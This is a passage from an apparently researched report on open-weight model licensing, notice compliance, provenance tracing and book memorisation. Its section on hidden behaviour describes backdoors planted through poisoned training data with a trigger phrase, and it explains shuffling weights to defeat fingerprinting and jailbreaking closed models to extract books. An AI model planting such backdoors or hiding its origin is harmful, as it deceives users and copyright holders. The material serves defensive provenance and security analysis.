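The definition also excludes most of the commercial conditions. K3's licence singles out hosting businesses, and Devstral 2's discriminates against large companies and their staff, which the fifth point forbids. K2's display duty is a closer case. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, raised it in a personal capacity on one of the organisation's mailing lists. His message, *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025), noted that some people already considered the clause incompatible with the definition. "Badgeware" is a nickname for software whose users must display the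 author's name or logo. The OSI approved a licence of that type in 2007, so a display duty doesn't by itself disqualify a licence. But K2's duty applies only to successful products and assumes that they have a user interface, and the tenth point requires licences to be technology-neutral, so the OSI would probably reject it.

### How common use policies are

Chae and colleagues measured how often developers set such limits. They checked the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 for safety-related keywords, an acceptable use policy and a licence. The keywords came from a list of AI risks by NIST, the US standards agency.

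Nearly all the models (498) had a card, and 425 stated a licence. Permissive licences covered 307 models (61.4%). Of these, 223 used Apache 2.0, 63 used MIT, and the rest used several less common licences. Only 106 models (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. For 89 of them, the policy was part of a custom licence such as Llama's. The other 17 were Gemma models with a separate policy.

The 21.2% figure excludes Alibaba's policy because the model cards for its Qwen models don't refer to it. Qwen models made up 96 of the 500, and counting the policy would have raised the share to 40.4%. Leaving it out makes sense for measuring what a downloader is likely to see, but not for measuring how many developers have tried to set rules.

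By the same count, at most about a dozen models had other licences, a group that includes "modified MIT", so near-MIT licences were rare among the most-downloaded models in January. The count predates Kimi K3, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.3. Download rankings also favour small models that people can run cheaply, while the new conditions mostly apply to large ones.

A model's popularity made little difference to how thoroughly its developer documented risks. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety keywords in model cards, and the developer's identity mattered far more. A keyword count is a crude measure, though, because a card can mention bias or chemical weapons without containing anything useful about them. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that many safety sections consist of general disclaimers.

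### Does a permissive licence override a separate policy?

Suppose a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and publishes a policy on its website that forbids using the model for surveillance. A company then does so anyway. Chae and colleagues argue that the policy doesn't bind the company, because section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without limiting their purpose, and section 4 lists everything people must do when they redistribute the work. They add that section 9 doesn't require users to accept anything.

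The last point appears to be a mistake. Section 9 of Apache 2.0 covers people who offer warranties or support when they pass the software on. Section 9 of the GPL is the one that makes acceptance unnecessary. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this, and it is even stronger for MIT, which permits people to deal in the software "without restriction" subject only to the notice condition.

But a court would consider what the developer offered, and the licence file may not be the only evidence of that. If the model card said "Apache 2.0, subject to our use policy", the developer could argue that the two documents formed one offer, since neither MIT nor Apache contains a clause saying it is the whole agreement. The company would answer that the developer wrote both documents, so the contradiction should be interpreted against it, a principle courts often apply to standard terms. If neither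 the card nor the licence mentions the policy, as with Qwen's, the developer has hardly any argument that the policy was part of the offer.

A developer can also ask users for a separate promise. If a company clicked a button agreeing not to use the model for surveillance, that could be a binding contract even though the copyright licence would have allowed the surveillance. It is therefore too strong to say that the licence overrides a policy the user agreed to. The promise would bind only that user, however, and not someone who got the weights from a mirror site.

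To remove the conflict, Chae and colleagues propose a revised version of Apache 2.0 for models, with the use policy attached. The terms would then be consistent, but the licence would no longer be open source. Enforcing it would still depend on copyright in the weights or on the user's agreement.

### Enforcing the conditions

To enforce a condition, a developer first has to show that the user knew about it, and labels can make that harder. ScanCode LicenseDB files the K2 licence under "Permissive", so a company whose software automatically approves permissive licences might never notice the display duty. People who downloaded MiniMax M2 while its label read "mit" can argue that they took it on those terms. Since only about a fifth of popular models mention a use policy, many users have never had a chance to read one.

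Most of these licences don't require a signature, so a user may know the terms without having agreed to them. That is a problem if the developer has no copyright in the weights and must rely on a contract. K3's approach is clever because the licence only has to get the host to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot can then rely on an ordinary commercial contract, whether or not a court would recognise copyright in the weights.

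Chae and colleagues suggest making people acknowledge the rules before they download a model. This would help with the first download, but not with copies that circulate afterwards.

Detecting a breach is easy in some cases and nearly impossible in others. Hosts have to advertise, so Moonshot can find unlicensed sellers of K3 by looking at public price lists. It can't as easily see how many tokens a licensed host sells, so auditing is an issue in its talks with the cloud companies. The maker of a consumer app may hide which model the app runs. Forbidden uses are the hardest to detect, because the developer can't see what people do with a model on their own machines.

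The remedies vary in a similar way. If a host sold $10 million worth of access to K3 without an agreement, Moonshot could point to its usual terms and claim up to $3 million. If someone used a model for surveillance, its developer would probably have lost nothing that a court could measure, and would need a court order to stop the use. Getting one may mean suing abroad. To sue an American host, Moonshot would have to bring its case in the United States, where officials are considering sanctions against it.

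### Do companies comply anyway?

Terms can influence behaviour even if nobody would win a lawsuit over them. A large company's lawyers read licences before its engineers use a model, and they usually prefer a model without doubtful terms to arguing over whether the terms are valid. In April 2025 Willison wrote that Llama's licence was "just limiting enough" to make people choose something else, now that good alternatives existed. One MiniMax user wrote that they might have to find another model "just to be sure". Chae and colleagues argue more broadly that published rules can shape what a community expects of its members, and that sites such as Hugging Face can remove models linked to repeated misuse.

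The best evidence comes from K3. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could have downloaded the weights in July and waited to see whether Moonshot sued, but a month later they were negotiating. Some smaller cloud platforms had already signed revenue-sharing agreements, according to The Jerusalem Post, and the Chinese company Chinasoft announced one publicly. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that customers of Microsoft's cloud could already get K3 through another host, Fireworks.

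Prices also suggest that hosts pay Moonshot a royalty. On the day Moonshot released the weights, seven providers offered K3 on OpenRouter, and Willison noted that most charged the same price as Moonshot. Hosts have different costs, so one would expect them to undercut each other. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* notes that this is unusual but finds no evidence that Moonshot fixes the price. A royalty that every host has to pay would help to explain the matching prices, as would hosts copying the official price in the first days.

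Hosts may sign mainly to get things from Moonshot that aren't in the download, rather than from fear of a lawsuit. The host Modal worked with Moonshot to support K3 from the first day, and Together AI's partnership also covers Moonshot's future open-weight models, according to Wallstreetcn. A host that ignored the licence would risk being last to get the next version. But Moonshot's bargaining power is limited because hosts can offer a model under plain MIT instead. In June, Willison (2026) rated one such model above every other text-only open-weight model in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*.

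Contracts between developers and hosts can also affect those who use a model through the host. Databricks's customer terms call the Kimi models "proprietary models developed by Moonshot", although anyone can download the weights. According to a commenter in the MiniMax discussion, the maker of the coding tool Cursor got Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks, so it had to follow Fireworks's contract rather than Moonshot's licence.

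Little formal enforcement is on public record. Meta sent takedown notices over the first Llama model but backed down, and Henderson and Lemley had found no lawsuit for damages or an injunction by the end of 2024. The signed K3 agreements are the clearest sign so far that a near-MIT condition can change what companies do. They all involve commercial hosts, which are visible, have money and want to keep working with the developer, while someone who plans to use a model for fraud has none of these reasons to obey a use policy.

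## Do notices and records of origin survive as models are copied and modified?

The plain MIT licence requires only that anyone who passes on a copy include the copyright notice and the licence text, which is far easier to meet than Moonshot's or Mistral's conditions. Many developers on Hugging Face leave the licence text out of their own releases, so people who copy those models have no licence text to pass on.

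### From dataset to application

A model usually reaches its users in stages. Someone publishes a dataset, and a developer trains a base model on it, generally along with many others. A second company fine-tunes or quantises the base model, and a third builds the derivative into an application. These parties may be in different countries and never contact one another.

The notice condition applies most clearly to anyone who distributes the base model's weights, modified or not. A company that publishes a fine-tuned GLM-5.2 should include Z.ai's notice and the MIT text, and so should the maker of an offline phone app that contains the weights. People who use the model through a server receive no copy, so the operator doesn't have to give them the notice. A program that contains only the model's name and downloads the weights from Hugging Face when first run probably doesn't need the notice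 either, because the user gets the copy from Hugging Face.

Anyone who republishes an MIT-licensed dataset must keep its notice. It is less clear whether this requirement extends to a model trained on the dataset, because the model isn't obviously a copy of it.

A model's weights can pass through several companies. Huxiu describes Alpie, the Indian company 169PI's model with 32 billion weights, which Indian media called the country's own DeepSeek. According to its documentation, it is derived from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers. The weights therefore started at Alibaba and passed through DeepSeek to 169PI, while R1 contributed only the text used in that training. A full set of notices would name Alibaba for the original weights and DeepSeek for its changes to them.

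### An audit of 124,278 supply chains

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, measured how much of this paperwork exists. They began with the records of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025, kept those with at least one "like", and added the models these descended from. From this set, they kept only the 39,942 models whose own page or an ancestor's page named a training dataset.

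To find applications, they searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for the models' names. A name can appear in a comment or a list, so they analysed the structure of each Python file to confirm that the code loaded the model. They also excluded projects with no GitHub stars. They found 124,278 complete chains from dataset to model to application, made up of 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

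The team downloaded the files where developers normally put licence information, such as LICENSE, NOTICE, COPYRIGHT and README, and ran them through ScanCode, a program that compares text with an index of more than 32,000 licences. They counted the licence text as present if at least 90% of it matched, and the copyright notice as present if ScanCode found at least one statement naming a copyright holder. They classed an item as compliant if it had both.

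They applied this test to the 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD labels. (BSD is another short permissive licence.)

| | Number tested | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

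Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Among the 15 verified organisations with the most followers, only 7 of 462 models and datasets had both the full licence text and a named copyright holder. None of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 had the full licence text. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences that 907 applications in the audit use, has an Apache label but no Apache text. Google's much older BERT model has the text but doesn't name a copyright holder.

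In the second half of the audit, Jewitt and colleagues searched for the copyright notices of the few compliant models in the applications that used them, ignoring differences in capitals, spaces and punctuation. Applications preserved the notice in 121 of 2,104 links to a compliant model (5.75%). Models preserved the notice in 16 of 58 links to a compliant dataset they were trained on (27.6%). Counted by application rather than by link, 142 of 2,227 applications (6.4%) kept a notice from any compliant dataset or model they used.

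### How far the figures go

The gap between models and GitHub applications is real but smaller than the table suggests, because the two groups were labelled differently. A model counted as MIT-licensed if its Hugging Face page had an MIT tag, even if it had no licence file. The team labelled applications from the files themselves, so a project with no licence information was left out of the comparison. The whole collection, before this selection, gives a fairer comparison: 93.4% of models and 39.8% of applications had no licence file.

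Jewitt and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the two sites. GitHub shows people a list of files, and a LICENSE file at the top is a long-standing convention. Hugging Face asks uploaders to enter a licence in the README header, and many apparently think that is enough. This seems a better explanation than carelessness, since Google and Meta have many lawyers.

The 5.75% figure is harder to interpret. The team found applications by looking for code that loads a model by name. Many such programs download the weights from Hugging Face when they run and contain no copy of them, so the MIT condition doesn't require a notice. Jewitt and colleagues conclude that "attribution obligations are routinely broken", but their data show only that the notices are absent, not how many of the applications needed one.

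The audit also doesn't measure whether fine-tuned models kept their base model's notice, although the condition applies most clearly at this step. The team used declared base models to trace training datasets.

The sample also does not represent the models in the news. The audit included only models with a named training dataset, either their own or an ancestor's, and developers of the strongest open-weight models seldom name theirs. The findings therefore probably apply more to small research and community models than to DeepSeek or GLM.

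The search missed too few files to explain why more than 95% of models lacked the text. When the team compared its search with full scans of 1,089 repositories, it had found at least some of the licence information in 93.6% of them, and had missed all of it in only 2.2% of the model repositories.

### Does a missing licence file take away the permission?

Jewitt and colleagues also argue that if a repository has an MIT label but no MIT text, reuse may fall outside the licence. Ordinary copyright, which reserves copying to the owner, would then apply. They note that they aren't lawyers, and their argument looks too strong for models that developers upload themselves.

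A developer who chooses "MIT" from a list on its model page has told the public which terms apply. The licence text is short, standard and easy to find, so a court could readily treat the label as a reference to it. A developer who argued otherwise would be suing people for doing what it had invited them to do, and a court could prevent that, for example by finding an implied licence. The licence's condition refers to "the above copyright notice", so where the developer wrote no notice, the user has none to keep. *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which Jewitt and colleagues cite, was different because Katzer's company had left out names and notices that the volunteers had put in their files.

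Their argument also assumes that copyright in the weights is available as a fallback. An American court would probably find that copyright doesn't protect the weights, although that finding wouldn't extend to the code in the same repository.

A label is much weaker evidence of a model's licence when someone other than the developer chose it. If a stranger re-uploads a restricted model and tags it "mit", the tag gives nobody permission, because the stranger had no right to grant it. Developers also change labels, as MiniMax did with M2, and a user who saved no licence file may later struggle to prove which terms applied on the day of the download. A missing file therefore mostly makes the terms harder to prove. A careful company can keep a dated copy of the model page, put the standard MIT text in the folder with the weights, and ask the developer whose name belongs in the copyright line.

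### Rakuten AI 3.0

On 17 March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. A government programme, GENIAC, had paid part of the training cost. Rakuten released the model under Apache 2.0. It said it had developed the model "by leveraging the best from the open source community" and adding its own bilingual data, engineering and research, but the announcement doesn't mention DeepSeek.

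Within a day, developers had opened the configuration file that comes with the weights. According to King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), the file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3", and the model had the same number and width of layers as DeepSeek V3. Rakuten's (2026) model card on Hugging Face lists 671 billion weights, with 37 billion active for each token, the same as V3.

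A configuration file specifies which architecture the loading software should build. Anyone may train new weights for a published architecture, so the file alone doesn't prove that weights were copied. According to Huxiu, the American company Thinking Machines did something like this with Inkling, a model of 975 billion weights whose documentation credits DeepSeek-V3 for part of the design. Rakuten provided better evidence of copying when it responded to the complaints by adding a NOTICE file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. Its first upload had included only its own Apache licence and left out DeepSeek's MIT licence file. King of Computer Media reported that Rakuten had made no public statement as of 20 March.

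If V3 was under the MIT licence, Rakuten was free to fine-tune it, take public money for doing so and offer its own contribution under Apache 2.0. But it would have broken the licence's one condition by publishing the weights without DeepSeek's notice and the MIT permission text. Adding the notice later largely fixes this, if the new file includes both DeepSeek's name and the permission text.

Not every version of DeepSeek's V3 was under the MIT licence. In *License*, a user called mrfakename asked DeepSeek to add a licence to V3's page on Hugging Face, and the discussion identified a separate file with DeepSeek's own terms for the model. The page showed no licence label because DeepSeek's licence wasn't on the site's standard list, even though the repository contained it. A participant in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, confirmed that the code for V2 and V3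 was under MIT and the models were under DeepSeek's own agreement. DeepSeek moved later releases of V3 to MIT.

Rakuten's announcement and model card don't identify the version it used. If it started from the original V3, it was bound by DeepSeek's agreement, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces. That agreement requires anyone who distributes a derivative to mark the files they changed, supply a copy of the agreement and make its use restrictions binding on recipients. Plain Apache 2.0 contains no such restrictions, so adding a NOTICE file wouldn't have been enough. The published accounts all treat V3 as MIT-licensed and don't mention the possibility that DeepSeek's agreement applied.

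Later copies may not keep the credit to DeepSeek. The Hugging Face user rakuten-junliu offers *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, a quantised version of RakutenAI-3.0. Its card mentions the "DeepSeek-V3 architecture" and describes the licence as "Apache 2.0, same as the base model", but includes no DeepSeek copyright notice. Someone who reads only that card would conclude that Rakuten's licence is the only one that applies.

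Rakuten had a motive to be vague about its model's origin, since a model that the state subsidises as a national achievement looks less impressive with a Chinese company's name on it. The Saudi company HUMAIN was in a similar position in September, when it presented HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Commenters noticed that it was exactly the same size as MiniMax M3, and Sultan Alfaifi, who had announced it, then confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax's model. By contrast, Singapore's national AI programme disclosed its source in the name of its derivative, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.

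Huxiu, which collected these cases, also mocks the South Korean company Upstage for copying components from GLM without removing the Chinese developer's copyright marks. But permissive licences require developers to keep those marks. If journalists treat a surviving notice as embarrassing, developers have another reason to delete it.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, an AI coding tool, launched a programming model, Composer 2, in the same month. Developers who inspected its API responses found the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", which Cursor presumably had not meant to reveal. The first part stands for Kimi K2.5, and "rl" is usually short for reinforcement learning, a form of further training.

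According to Huxiu, Cursor then acknowledged that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 and that it had access to the model through a licensed partnership with the hosting company Fireworks. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and said that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation for Composer 2.

Kimi K2.5's licence requires very successful products to display the model's name, so Cursor might have had to show users that name if it had simply downloaded the weights. The arrangement with Fireworks probably replaced that requirement with other terms, and Moonshot's friendly response is consistent with that. The plain MIT licence has no such requirement, so under it the base model could have remained anonymous indefinitely.

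Rakuten distributed weights and initially left out the required notice. Cursor distributed no weights and may have met all its obligations. In both cases, outsiders learned the model's origin from a technical detail that someone had forgotten or been unable to change.

### What the MIT notice leaves out

Even if everyone complied with the licence, a typical notice would not show which of a developer's models the weights came from. It consists of a year and the name of someone who claims rights in the material, followed by the standard text. Z.ai could use the same notice for several versions of GLM. The notice also doesn't show whether a company took the weights or only some of the code.

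The MIT licence doesn't require anyone to name the base model, describe their changes or disclose the training data. Apache 2.0 does require a statement that files have changed, as DeepSeek's older agreement did, but "we modified this file" could mean that someone rounded the weights or retrained the model for months. Distillation leaves even less record of a model's origin, because it doesn't trigger the notice condition.

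Provenance records therefore depend mostly on what people volunteer. Hugging Face has fields in which uploaders can name a base model and training datasets. Jewitt and colleagues found that 568,496 of the 1.92 million models named a base model (29.6%) and 136,890 named at least one training dataset (7.1%). Some of the others are original models with no base to declare, so 29.6% understates how often the makers of derivatives fill in the field. This caveat does not apply to the dataset figure, since every trained model learned from some data. Readers cannot tell from either field alone whether the uploader's entry is correct.

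Missing records can also hide restrictions. If a base model's licence forbids commercial use and someone labels a derivative "mit", the new label doesn't remove the ban, but a person who downloads the derivative sees only that label. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face for such conflicts. About 35% of the patterns it found in chains of licences contained an incompatible step, most often from non-commercial terms to terms that allow commercial use.

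### Technical ways to establish origin

Ajibode and colleagues also tried to fill the gaps automatically. Their method, SemFin, gives a trained classifier the tags on a model's page and the names, but not the values, of the settings in its configuration file. Models need this file to load in Hugging Face's standard software. The setting names are useful because fine-tuned and quantised models often lack general settings such as "temperature", which controls randomness, and have gained others that relate to quantisation or to a particular task.

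SemFin identified the model type correctly 97.7% of the time and the kind of task 91.3% of the time. These results are of limited use for tracing a model's parent, because a model type is a broad family of architectures that can include thousands of unrelated models. SemFin also predicts missing licences, but a predicted licence is a statistical guess about what the uploader would have written, and it can't give anybody permission.

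The method is more useful for mapping how people reuse models. After SemFin filled in the missing labels, the number of chains in which the researchers could follow each step of reuse roughly quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. (They describe this as an expansion of 75.9%, which is the new chains' share of the final total.) The share of licence patterns with a conflict rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%, so the visible part of the site had given a fairly good idea of the rate of conflicts but not their number.

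Comparing the weights themselves is a more direct test. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, and their weights in corresponding positions are normally unrelated. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the layers of a fine-tuned copy remain strongly correlated with the same layers of the original. The Beijing court in the Douyin case relied on this kind of comparison.

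Someone who wants to hide a copy can shuffle it. In a simple two-layer block, the first layer *A* produces a list of intermediate values, a function *f* acts on each value separately, and the second layer *B* combines the results, giving *B f*(*Ax*) for an input *x*. Suppose *P* is a reordering of the intermediate values. Replace *A* with *PA* and *B* with *BP*⁻¹, and the output stays the same:

*BP*⁻¹ *f*(*PAx*) = *BP*⁻¹*P f*(*Ax*) = *B f*(*Ax*)

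The shuffled model behaves exactly as before, but comparing its weights with the original's position by position no longer finds a match. A good fingerprinting method must undo the shuffle or compare quantities that the shuffle doesn't change. Both approaches require the suspect model's weights. If a model is available only through an API, as Composer 2 is, an investigator can only compare its answers with the original's, or test for secret responses to unusual prompts if the original developer trained any in. Similar answers are weaker evidence of copying than matching weights, because distillation can also produce them.

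Developers can sign a model file so that people can check whether their copy has been changed. The developer uses a hash function to reduce the file to a short number, typically of 256 bits, and signs that number with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can hash their own copy and check the result against the signature. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and the chance that an accidental change leaves a 256-bit hash the same is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The check detects a tampered copy on a mirror site, but a legitimate quantised version also fails, because nearly every byte is different. Whoever makes the derivative has to sign the new file and state which original it came from.

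That statement can go in an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and licences. It is modelled on the lists that software companies already keep of the parts in their programs. Jewitt and colleagues mention two software standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, that now have extensions for AI. The law firms in the earlier example could use such a list, with a hash for each component, to confirm that their model descends from the GLM-5.2 that Z.ai published, as long as they trust the company that says so. A signature shows who made a claim about training and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim is true.

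The MIT licence requires none of this, so a customer who wants signed files or a bill of materials has to ask for them in a contract.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A user may know who made a model and still not know what it will do. A backdoor is a behaviour that training has tied to a trigger, such as a rare phrase. For example, a coding model might write sound programs unless a particular bank's name appears in the file. Ordinary tests would probably miss this because they don't contain the trigger.

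An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping poisoned examples into training data that other people will use. Checking each dataset separately may not catch it, because the backdoor might appear only after training on the poisoned set together with other data.

The MIT licence doesn't protect users from a model with a backdoor. Under it, the developer disclaims all warranties, and a compromised model can still carry a complete copyright notice. A valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because the developer may have signed the file without knowing about poisoned training data. A company that downloads weights for sensitive work has to test them itself and limit what the model can do unsupervised.

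If someone discovered a backdoor in a widely used base model, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, it could persist in many derivatives, and records of origin would help identify them. Hugging Face could list the derivatives whose makers had named the base model, but users of an unlabelled copy would have to compare its weights with the original's to learn whether it came from that model.

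## What does the licence leave open about training data and distillation from other models?

A developer can license only the rights it holds. When Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, it gives up its own claims against users, but not those of a novelist whose book it may have used for training or of another AI company whose model it may have distilled. The licence also disclaims any warranty of "noninfringement", so Z.ai doesn't promise that no such claims exist.

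Authors' copyright claims are a bigger risk to a model's users than AI companies' complaints about distillation. Copyright binds anyone who copies a work, even someone who has never heard of it, while a complaint about distillation rests mainly on terms of service that only the AI company's customers accepted.

Authors' rights in their works do not depend on whether the developer has copyright in its own weights. Even if Z.ai cannot legally stop anyone from copying GLM-5.2, the file could still contain a novel whose copyright belongs to someone else.

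### How researchers find memorised text

A model learns general patterns from most of its training text, and these allow many plausible continuations. But it also memorises some passages, which means that training makes the original wording far more probable than any alternative. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of the first Harry Potter book. After the words "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assigns overwhelming probability to each successive token of the book's opening sentence.

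Nobody can point to the weights that encode a particular sentence, so researchers look for memorised text by trying to get the model to output it, which they call extraction. Extracting a long, distinctive passage shows that the weights encode it, but failing to extract it proves much less, because another prompt or method might have worked. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data.

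In the standard test, a researcher gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it continues word for word. Older versions looked only at the model's single most probable continuation, so the result was a yes or a no. But models usually pick tokens partly at random, and newer versions calculate how often the exact continuation would appear. For a continuation of 50 tokens, the probability is

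*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

where each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the text before it. The product shrinks quickly. Even if the model gives every token a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 14 models and 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and other developers used for training. The researchers picked 100 books at random. The other 100 included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

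For each book, the researchers took a 100-token passage, gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability of the next 50. They then moved ten characters along and repeated the test until the end of the book. They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or about once in a thousand attempts.

A model might produce a real sentence by chance, so they also tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training ended. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, one of those books, no continuation reached even a trillionth of the threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. They ran a similar check on Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, and it reproduced only widely repeated passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. The extractions they counted are therefore very unlikely to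 be coincidences, and the threshold probably misses some memorised text.

Most of the models had memorised very little of most books, with some extreme exceptions. The table shows how much of two books each model could reproduce in 50-token pieces, at three levels of probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
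|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 96% of *Harry Potter*. The same model's extraction rate for random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, so averages can hide extensive memorisation of a particular book. Defendants can use such low averages to describe memorisation as a rare bug.

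Models of similar size also differed in how much they memorised. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for an early DeepSeek model with 67 billion weights. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones. Longer prompts also recovered more text. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers supplied 800 tokens of the book instead of 50.

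These percentages don't measure how easily someone could get a whole book out of a model, because the tester has to own the book to supply the prompts. Cooper and colleagues tested whole-book extraction separately with Llama 3.1 70B. They typed "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had the model extend its own output 50 tokens at a time, using a search for the most probable continuation. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their program inserted the next chapter number. The model produced a 99.2% match for the 304-page book, with differences mostly in formatting and American spelling. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

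### Newer measurements

Lemley and Cooper summarise several later experiments, which mostly suggest more memorisation. A test that requires an exact match misses passages in which the model changes a comma or writes "Mom" for "Mum", although these would still infringe copyright. Counting near-exact passages raises the totals. A continuation with a probability of only 0.1% may also appear on the first attempt if the program searches for the most probable text, because every alternative can be even less probable.

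Closed models memorise books too. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting large parts of books from four commercial systems. They had to jailbreak GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3.

In March, Liu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on some books can make it reproduce other books from its original training. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model could therefore bring out text that the original seemed unable to produce. (A company that fine-tunes on legal contracts, as in the earlier example, may not see the same effect.)

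None of these results shows how much GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 has memorised. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 70B, and larger models generally memorise more. But the results for *The Alchemist* show that training choices also matter a great deal, and removing duplicates from the training data is known to reduce memorisation.

A user can't realistically check what a model was trained on. Cooper and colleagues used 394 days of processor time to test about 0.1% of Books3 on 14 models. At that rate, testing all of Books3 on those models would take one processor over a thousand years, and Books3 is only a small part of a large model's training data.

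### Is a memorised book a copy?

American copyright law defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". The format doesn't matter, so a JPEG file is a copy of a photograph even though it consists of numbers and leaves out some detail.

Lemley and Cooper think courts will ask how easily someone can extract the work from a model. Since a short prompt and ordinary code produce nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, a court would probably find that the model contains a copy of the book. The same methods recover almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, so the model probably doesn't contain a copy of it in any legal sense, even though Meta trained on it.

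It is hard to decide whether a model contains a book that it produces only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If a model produces a passage once in a thousand tries, it produces other texts the remaining 999 times, and nobody would say that all of those were already stored in it. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet* if someone types it, but it doesn't contain the play. The video game *No Man's Sky* generates planets when a player arrives, and Lemley and Cooper expect that a court wouldn't treat unvisited planets as fixed in the game.

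They also give the main objection to this reasoning. The passage from the book might have a probability of one in a thousand, compared with one in a hundred million for each of the other outputs, and only training on the book explains that difference. They still tentatively conclude that a model probably contains no copy of a work that takes thousands of attempts to extract. Their newer results weaken this conclusion, because a better search method can often retrieve such a passage on the first attempt.

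The US Copyright Office takes a broader view. It considers anything the weights contain to be a fixed copy, because the weights are fixed in a tangible medium. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cites no case to support this.

Under their own test, a model from which nobody can extract a novel today might count as a copy of that novel in two years if somebody finds a better extraction method, even though the file hasn't changed. They consider this result unsatisfying and would prefer a rule about what models output. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in several of the lawsuits they discuss, though he had no clients as of July 2026. His view that some models probably do contain copies runs against those former clients' interests.

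### Munich and London

Courts in England and Germany reached opposite results within a week of each other in November 2025.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image model with downloadable weights. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which means importing, possessing or dealing with an article while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is an "infringing copy" (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*). Justice Joanna Smith rejected that claim on 4 November because the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (judgment quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

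The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. On 11 November the regional court held that the model contained copies of the lyrics and that the outputs also infringed copyright. The case was under appeal in mid-2026, according to Lemley and Cooper.

The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA had outputs that matched the lyrics. As the law firm Burges Salmon explains, Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. Getty argued that the model was still an infringing copy, because making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain. The London court therefore didn't have to decide how to treat a model that demonstrably reproduces a work.

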